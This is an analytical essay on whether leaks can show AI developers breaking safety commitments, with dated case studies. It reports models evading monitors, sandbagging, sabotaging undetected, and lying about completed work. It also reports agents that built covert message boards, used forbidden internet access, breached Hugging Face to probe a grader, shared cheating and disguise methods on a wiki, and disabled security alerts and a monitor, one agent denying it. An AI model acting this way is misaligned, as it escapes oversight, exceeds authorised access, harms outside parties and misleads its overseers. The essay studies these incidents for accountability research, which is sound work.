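OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the tests said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

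A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was long enough to complete them. The team had started rehearsing a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

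These preparations make the week sound less reckless, and they show that a test's length is a poor measure of its thoroughness. But OpenAI had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and the testers' rehearsals could not make up for that. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

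*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave a harsher account that October. One source said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o the day before Google showed its new AI products.

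Accounts differ on whether OpenAI finished the tests, which matters more than whether they took seven days or nine. The member of the testing team told the Post that it had. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The rule on the system card depended on a model's rating rather than the length of testing, so launching without a final rating might have broken it, but a short round of tests would not have.

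OpenAI's own publications partly support the picture of a hurried launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The late testing may have an innocent explanation. Held said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and the later tests may have covered those features.

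The complaints continued with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and that Sam Altman had pushed for a quick launch to impress investors. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the OpenAI board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Outsiders can do little to settle this dispute, because whether a model was ready is a matter of judgement and neither side offered a date or a score that anyone could check.

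### A disputed persuasion score

After GPT-4o launched, an OpenAI safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said the researcher told coworkers that the risk might be "high" instead of "medium". If that was right, OpenAI's own rule barred it from offering the model to the public.

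OpenAI said the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence, because people may never realise that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. OpenAI may well be right about the flaw, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how both sets of tests worked.

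The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of the story, and Fortune confirmed them with several sources. This is good evidence that the launch was hurried and that people inside OpenAI disagreed about the rating. It does not show which rating was right, because the sources could all be accurately repeating the result of a faulty test.

OpenAI downgraded persuasion when it revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI considered the change reasonable and said persuasion was hard to evaluate before a model's release. That difficulty makes it more plausible that the later tests of GPT-4o were flawed, but it is also a reason to doubt the original "medium" rating.

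### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's eight sources said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

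Better preparation could explain part of the change, as it did with GPT-4o, because a team that has its questions and evaluators ready can work much faster than one that is still designing its tests. But preparation would not explain the cut in resources. If eight people agree about a deadline they worked under or knew about, the deadline was probably real.

When Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. This reply was weak because the sources had described what OpenAI did, and a new policy cannot show how long earlier tests lasted. Still, the shorter periods would have broken a promise only if OpenAI had committed to a minimum time or to tests that it could not finish in a few days. The law did not offer much of a check either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit papers, told City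 AM (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*) that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do.

### The design of GPT-6 Astra

The leak about GPT-6 Astra was much more technical. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that the model used a design called recurrent depth, which made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI searched for the source and later dismissed three safety researchers.

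An ordinary language model passes information through its stack of layers once before writing each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with recurrent depth repeats some of those layers before it writes. Understanding AI gives the example of a model that uses all of its 100 layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. But people can read only what the model writes, so they cannot follow the extra steps.

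The amount of looping therefore matters a lot. According to a summary by Trade The News, The Information also reported that OpenAI had limited looping in Astra to keep its written reasoning readable. If the summary is accurate, the leak included an important point in OpenAI's favour.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but, Gizmodo noted, did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", meaning that Astra goes through at most about twice as many steps in a row as GPT-4 did before writing each token.

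*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online forum post, concluded that Pachocki's reply had eased the worst fears. It still treated the design as a step towards models that do more of their reasoning out of sight. Outsiders can't check his figure without details of both models. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If companies published that estimate, readers could compare models without learning their full designs.

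OpenAI released Astra two days after the article and conceded part of the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

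In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, so the results show what it can do but not how often it does so in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company still called the decline in monitorability serious. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need stronger monitoring, perhaps by getting models to write down more of their reasoning or by examining their internal activity.

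The main dispute is now about the cause of the decline. According to The Stack, OpenAI said it was confident that changes to Astra's architecture had not made the model harder to monitor. The company linked the decline to Astra's improved ability to complete tasks without writing out its reasoning. An independent test cited by Understanding AI supports the second point. In that test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would have solved about 68%.

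But recurrent depth could be one reason for that ability, which would make the design indirectly responsible. Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's technical explanation of such designs leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. The best test would be to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that does not loop. Only OpenAI could run that comparison, and neither the leak nor the company's replies included one.

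The article does not prove that OpenAI broke a commitment, even if it described the design accurately. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, but that wording does not specify how much of a decline would be unacceptable. OpenAI had probably prepared its safety documents before the article appeared, so the public would have learned about the test results anyway. The leak added a possible cause for those results.

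### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint's republication of the report. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

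OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credited the news to The New York Times, so at least two newspapers had the story at about the same time. A senior manager also gave an interview about it, so OpenAI may have briefed reporters itself, which makes the story a doubtful example of a leak.

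However the story became public, it describes a safeguard working. Researchers ran tests, the model did badly, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release on the eve of its annual developer conference. In 2024, its safety teams had been unable to change GPT-4o's launch date. The cancellation is evidence that test results can change OpenAI's decisions, though it doesn't establish that the company now always puts them before deadlines.

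The public account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the report did not name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Jain's published remarks did not include a score or define the bar, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed badly or only just missed. OpenAI also ruled out only a public launch. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. The decision therefore leaves open what OpenAI's own staff may do with the model.

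The result also showed how quickly published evaluations go out of date. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors had flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The next version got worse at respecting those limits, so a good result for one model is limited evidence about its successor.

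Companies have obvious reasons to publicise decisions like this. OpenAI also told Fortune (2026) that it delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks, partly to ensure the launch was safe. It had no similar reason to volunteer that it had squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week. The public can therefore learn good news about testing from official statements but may depend on leaks for the bad news.

### What would prove a breach

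A leaked test result can prove that a developer broke a promise, but only alongside a lot of other information. Under OpenAI's 2024 rule, the strongest evidence that the GPT-4o launch broke the rule would have been a final scorecard, dated before the launch, that rated the model "high" with its safeguards in place. Readers would also have needed some assurance that the test was sound. The persuasion leak offered only a possible rating from after the launch, and OpenAI disputed the method.

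Showing that a company broke a promise about timing takes much less evidence, because a leaked calendar can be enough without any test scores. GPT-4o's launch date was already public, so an authentic record of when the tests ended could have settled whether OpenAI finished them before launch. The reporters instead had conflicting accounts from anonymous sources.

A leaked schedule can't show whether the tests were any good, and the OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring didn't show what the tests had found. A schedule is also almost useless as evidence against a developer that promised only to test "as appropriate", which could mean six months or a single week.

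## Internal deployment and incidents with unreleased models

A developer that promises to test a model before launch can still use it internally for weeks or months beforehand. The model may write the company's code and help build its successors, with access that no customer would get. It may also run with fewer protections. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face lacked several controls that the company applies to the versions its customers use.

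Outsiders see little of internal deployment because it lacks the events that make a release visible. A launch has a date, so a reporter can ask whether the tests had finished by then, and customers complain when a product misbehaves. Internal use may never involve a formal decision. One team may get access, then another, until an experiment has become an everyday tool. A leaker might then have no single document to pass on, and it would be hard to say when the tests should have been finished.

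The wording of the frameworks adds to the difficulty. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined deployment as the ways of "releasing a technology for external impact", which left out use by the company's own staff. In its newer governance framework, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment, so skipping an assessment during development would not breach that wording.

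### What five companies said about internal use

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment". OpenAI said they came after, and another company said it had completed them before. A third gave a partial answer, saying that before such deployment it had completed the outside tests for cyber-offence, scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances).

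The companies also differed on what they required before broad internal use. One had no formal risk management requirements, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its promise of extra safeguards for models with Critical capabilities and said it had no such models. It therefore identified no requirement for the models its staff were using.

Two companies said they restricted access to "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. One of them also had protections against misuse, and the other logged all internal use for at least 30 days. No company selected the options for analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity or for monitoring outputs live, though one said its safeguards varied too much for a simple answer.

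These were the companies' own answers, and nobody appears to have audited them. OpenAI's answer about timing is fairly credible because it was unflattering. It described the company's practice, which leaks about internal deployment had hardly covered. It did not reveal a broken promise, since the older pledges on testing concerned public releases.

### Microsoft's test in India

In the best-known early case, a developer's partner tested a model on the public. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4.

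In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot said it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more serious account in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed that a version of Bing Microsoft tested in India in 2022 contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or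 any other OpenAI model.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The confirmation contradicted Shaw's denial but apparently did not cover the missing clearance, which is what would show that the safety process failed.

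The public first heard the allegation at least 17 months after the test, and Microsoft confirmed it more than three years after the test. Kokotajlo was a named source, but he was repeating what others had told him, so his claim alone could not settle the matter. Confirmation took this long even though ordinary people had used the model and complained about it, and a model that only employees use would not generate such complaints.

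### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI blames the attack on Hugging Face mainly on a research model that it never intended to release, which it calls Internal Model 1. In May and June 2026, the company was training several such models by having agents attempt tasks and rewarding success. For many tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package storage service that OpenAI ran internally.

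On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May an agent had also found that Artifactory, which could itself reach the internet, would send requests to outside addresses on the agent's behalf.

A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the board, and the security team unintentionally erased its messages when it rebuilt Artifactory. By the time the rebuild was finished on 8 July, the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

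OpenAI had meanwhile restarted its cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

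Most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers from the test's public code. But they had also read that the grader checked whether an agent had used the intended method, so they kept attacking. OpenAI's grader had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. METR investigated with Redwood Research and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. It likewise thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and it found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Others declined, and one described what it saw on the board as "clearly unethical".

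The finding most relevant to a safety framework is that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it covered many of the company's major training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

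OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that the next day it connected them to the Hugging Face break-in and told Hugging Face. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI instead learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so by OpenAI's dates the public knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

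### The wiki and the other incidents

OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, published the evidence on 4 September. They found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the wiki since May to exchange ways of cheating on tasks and disguising their behaviour.

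The researchers found the posts by searching the internet, but insiders revealed how OpenAI had handled them. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a copy of the Reuters report. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigating the incident. It acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

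OpenAI later said that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. This explanation helps to establish that OpenAI's silence was deliberate, which the posts alone could not have shown.

On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, left messages for one another in Artifactory and searched for other people's exposed access keys. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. In the October case, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to cite. In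 April 2026, agents told to use only local files shared a workbook over the public internet. The latest incident was in August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, including an internal one, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had also reported that its agents had interfered with US government websites. The Associated Press dated those incidents to the summer.

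The table gives the dates for the incidents whose timing is reasonably clear, with the delay from the event to public knowledge.

| Incident and when it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 20 July, with early signs in late May | The attack on 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
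| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May 2026 | Weeks before publication | 4 September (3 to 4 months) | Outside researchers, with unnamed insiders |
| OpenAI models upload material to public sites, October 2025 and January 2026 | Not public | 16 September (about 11 and 8 months) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents share a workbook online, April 2026 | Not public | 16 September (about 5 months) | OpenAI |
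| Unreleased OpenAI model misbehaves, August 2026 | August | 16 September (2 to 7 weeks) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | Not public | 30 July (3 to 4 months after the earliest) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents interfere with US government websites, summer 2026 | Not public | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents weaken its monitoring, 3 and 6 October 2026 | Not public | 20 October (17 and 14 days) | OpenAI |

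Only the wiki case came to light largely through a leak, and outside researchers had also found that activity independently. A victim exposed the attack on Hugging Face, and the developers announced the rest. CNA says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The public did learn more about the causes from leaks, such as the OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring.

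The table can't show how many incidents remain secret. OpenAI said its six reports did not cover every case it knew about. The company's many entries may reflect worse conduct, more disclosure or the scrutiny that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express notes that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened.

The dates on which developers learned of their own incidents are the information most often missing from the table. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed the six incidents in the previous six months, although the earliest took place in October 2025. Both statements could be true if OpenAI discovered the October upload at least four months after it happened. Late detection by its monitoring would then account for much of the delay in disclosure, and the company's silence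 after the discovery would account for the rest. A leaked internal report with a date could show how long that silence lasted.

### Whether companies were trying to get ahead of leaks

Leaks could be few because companies disclosed incidents first, expecting that someone else would if they did not. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI published its six reports 12 days after the wiki story, having conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", as LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports. The October incidents are more suggestive because hardly anyone except an employee could have exposed them. They were internal, and OpenAI listed no affected outside party, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

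In other cases the pressure to disclose plainly came from outside the company. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI admitted its role, and anyone who looked could read the wiki. Companies may also disclose incidents to reassure regulators or to support their case for slowing the industry down. In July OpenAI described problems it had found while staff were using an unreleased model, which it had taken down for more testing. The blogger thezvi welcomed the disclosure but thought it was a bad sign that such a step should count as good news.

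OpenAI also kept some incidents to itself for months, which it would have been less likely to do if it had seriously feared leaks. An incident that staff know about has a 17% chance of staying secret for five months if the chance of a leak is 30% a month, and a 59% chance if it is 10% a month. The long silences therefore suggest that leaks of this kind were unlikely. The evidence is weak, because the September reports covered only incidents that had not already come out, and because few reporters before the attack on Hugging Face would have cared that a model had uploaded a file.

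### OpenAI's disclosure process

Under the process OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They decide whether to publish and, if so, put the case on one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days.
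- Cases that need a minor investigation should become public within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out.

OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation. It can also delay the details for legal or security reasons. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

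The deadlines are weakest for the most serious cases. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, and the wiki case might have too, because it involved someone else's site. An employee who disagreed with a decision to stay silent could appeal only to other people at OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

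OpenAI defended its earlier silence by saying that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. But it accepted that the wiki case did not fit neatly into the code's categories, so OpenAI's defence was at least partly fair.

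The October incidents were an early test of the process. On 3 October an employee asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn feedback from Slack into test tasks, and told it not to send any messages about the work. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving a program, then denied it. Both models were already publicly available, so these were failures of internal deployment rather than of an unreleased model. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that OpenAI rated the incident highly critical and changed its internal coding system to block such attempts.

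The first case also exposed a weakness in another of OpenAI's new rules. Under this rule, introduced after the attack on Hugging Face, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, but this doesn't help if an agent has stopped the alert from being sent.

OpenAI published reports on both incidents on 20 October, 12 business days after the first and 10 after the second, or one fewer in each case if the company observed the federal holiday on 12 October. Counted from the incidents, both reports would have met the 12-day deadline and missed the six-day one. If OpenAI starts counting only when an employee flags a case, it could have met either deadline. An authentic copy of the case file, with the date of the flag and the chosen track, would show whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Few other commitments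 on internal deployment could be checked with a single leaked document.

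## What a leak, or the absence of one, proves

Few leaks have settled a question as clearly as a dated case file would. The table below sorts fifteen leaks by kind of commitment and by whether each showed a rule, a decision or a practice. Three need explanation first.

In 2025 Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus to reproduce a long document about the character the company wanted it to have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was genuine, according to the Future of Life Institute's index.

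In the second case, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' networks in May 2026 during a test run by the security company Irregular. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had accidentally left the system connected to the internet, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google learned of the break-ins in late July and confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google says it informed the three companies and the federal authorities, so the Journal's tip could have come from any of them, from Irregular or from Google's own staff.

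The third leak is broader and vaguer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, some of these models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false version for the monitors. That is alarming, but it isn't a breach, because the models are unreleased and a safety framework may require a company to hold back a model like this.

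| Kind of commitment | Leak, and when it became public | Rule | Decision | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Meta's chatbot standards, August 2025 | Yes | Approval only | No |
| Content rules | Claude's character document, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Employment terms | OpenAI's exit papers, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Several cases |
| Contracts and resources | None | – | – | – |
| Weight security | OpenAI's silence about a 2023 intrusion, July 2024 | No | Yes | No |
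| Weight security | Anthropic's exposed files and source code, March 2026 | No | No | Two lapses |
| Weight security | Complaints about access to OpenAI's code, November 2026 | No | No | Alleged |
| Evaluations | GPT-4o's hurried tests, July 2024 | No | Yes | One round |
| Evaluations | Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | No | No | Alleged |
| Evaluations | Design of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Yes, but disputed | No |
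| Evaluations | Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 (possibly a briefing) | No | Yes | No |
| Internal deployment | Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, April 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's silence about the German wiki, September 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Internal deployment | Emails about poor monitoring at OpenAI, September 2026 | No | Yes | Alleged |
| Internal deployment | Google's silence about Gemini's break-ins, September 2026 (possibly a leak) | No | Yes | No |
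| Internal deployment | Staff fears about unreleased models, November 2026 | No | No | Alleged |

All three leaks of written rules concern chatbots or employment. The leaks about security, testing and internal use exposed single decisions, isolated lapses or practices described by unnamed people. The row for contracts and resources is empty because the best evidence about OpenAI's computing pledge came from a named former employee. There is therefore very little evidence that leaks often expose broken contracts and resource pledges.

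These fifteen examples were hand-picked, so the counts illustrate the pattern but can't be used to estimate how often leaks reach each kind of commitment. Twelve of them concern security, testing or internal use. They are weaker evidence against the claim that leaks rarely reach those areas than the count suggests, because seven of the twelve came out after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when reporters were looking for such stories.

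### What silence is worth

Most commitments have never featured in a leak. Let b be the chance, before any news, that a company has broken a particular commitment, and let d be the detection probability. If there are no false leaks, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a breach when nothing has leaked:

P(breach | no leak) = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

The numerator is the chance of a breach that stays hidden. The denominator adds the chance that the company kept its promise.

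If companies make 1,000 commitments and b is 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, they break 300 and keep 700. If d is 0.6, leaks expose 180 of the breaches and 120 stay hidden, so a commitment with no leak has a 120 in 820 chance of being broken. That is about 15%, half the original 30%. If d is only 0.05, leaks expose 15 breaches and 285 stay hidden, so the chance is 285 in 985, or about 29%, which is barely lower than 30%.

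The detection probability also depends on how long the public has waited. If d is 5% a year and the years are independent, it takes about 18 years of silence to lower the chance of a breach from 30% to 15%. Even an easily leaked document can take a while to come out. OpenAI's equity clause stayed out of the press for about five years, and the public first heard of the 2023 intrusion about 15 months after the staff did. Silence about a model released last month is therefore very weak evidence that the developer kept any of its commitments.

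The formula treats b and d as separate numbers, but they may be linked, because a company that expects nobody to find out has less reason to keep a burdensome promise. Suppose b is 0.4 for a commitment with a d of 0.05. If nothing leaks, the chance that the company broke the commitment is still 39%, so a reader who assumed the same b for every commitment would be too trusting about the ones that are hardest to check.

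Leak stories can also be false. Suppose again that companies break 30% of their commitments (b = 0.3), and that a damaging but mistaken story appears about 2% of the commitments they keep. If 60% of breaches leak (d = 0.6), a leak story is right about 93% of the time. If only 5% leak (d = 0.05), it is right 52% of the time, because genuine leaks are so scarce that mistakes make up nearly half of the stories. A report about stolen weights or a failed test therefore needs better corroboration than one about a contract, and it is usually harder to corroborate. Meta confirmed that its chatbot standards were real, for example, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the later persuasion tests of GPT-4o were sound.

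### Two companies with the same conduct

Differences in detection also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies have each made 10 commitments and broken 3. At the first, staff talk readily and reporters call often, so d, the chance that a breach becomes public, is 0.5. At the second, d is 0.1. On average, the public would learn of 1.5 breaches at the first company and 0.3 at the second.

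If each breach leaks independently, the first company will look worse about 76% of the time, the second will look worse only about 4% of the time, and they will tie in the remaining cases. There is a 73% chance that none of the second company's breaches will leak. Even if it had broken all 10 of its commitments, only one breach would leak on average, which is still fewer than at the first company. Dividing each company's count of leaked breaches by its own d would correct for this, but nobody knows the values of d for real developers.

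Irregular's tests in 2026 come close to a real example. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed incidents linked to the tests, and Irregular said the same problem had affected Google, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular told every affected developer in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July, and Google's case came out about seven weeks later. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure. Anyone who compared the two companies in August would have found public reports of break-ins by Claude but none by Gemini.

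Google says that Gemini did no damage and stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies, while ETV Bharat notes that Claude did not stop at that point. Google may have had a fair reason to think its own case was less serious, but outsiders couldn't judge that because Google stayed silent. Four companies' cases have become public, and a fifth company could still be keeping quiet about its own.

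### Why so many leaks concern OpenAI

OpenAI is involved in 11 of the 15 leaks in the table, counting Microsoft's test in India and Mills' report, which also covers Anthropic. Its conduct surely explains part of this. Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers found two of its worst incidents without help from its staff. OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

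But people at OpenAI also seem unusually willing to talk. Current and former employees of the company made up most of the signatories of the "right to warn" letter, and in 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. Meta has continued to enforce such terms. The Future of Life Institute cites an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. A former Meta employee who knew about a skipped safety test would have good reason to keep quiet.

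Press attention probably matters too. Dyck and colleagues found that the prospect of a better reputation did little to encourage people to expose corporate fraud, except for journalists in large cases. A reporter who exposes the maker of ChatGPT can expect far more readers than one who exposes Mistral or Z.ai.

Reporters' attention alone probably doesn't explain why there are more stories about OpenAI. If it did, the additional stories would tend to be minor or wrong. Some may be, but OpenAI has conceded the main facts of several serious ones, including its exit terms and its silence about the wiki. But Mills found similar fears at Anthropic and OpenAI when she reported on both, so Anthropic's shorter record may be partly due to how few reporters had asked. Her total of more than two dozen sources, however, does not show how many came from each company.

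The leaks are good evidence that OpenAI has fallen short of some of its assurances, but not that it has done so more often than Google or Meta.

### How the AI Safety Index treats leaks and missing evidence

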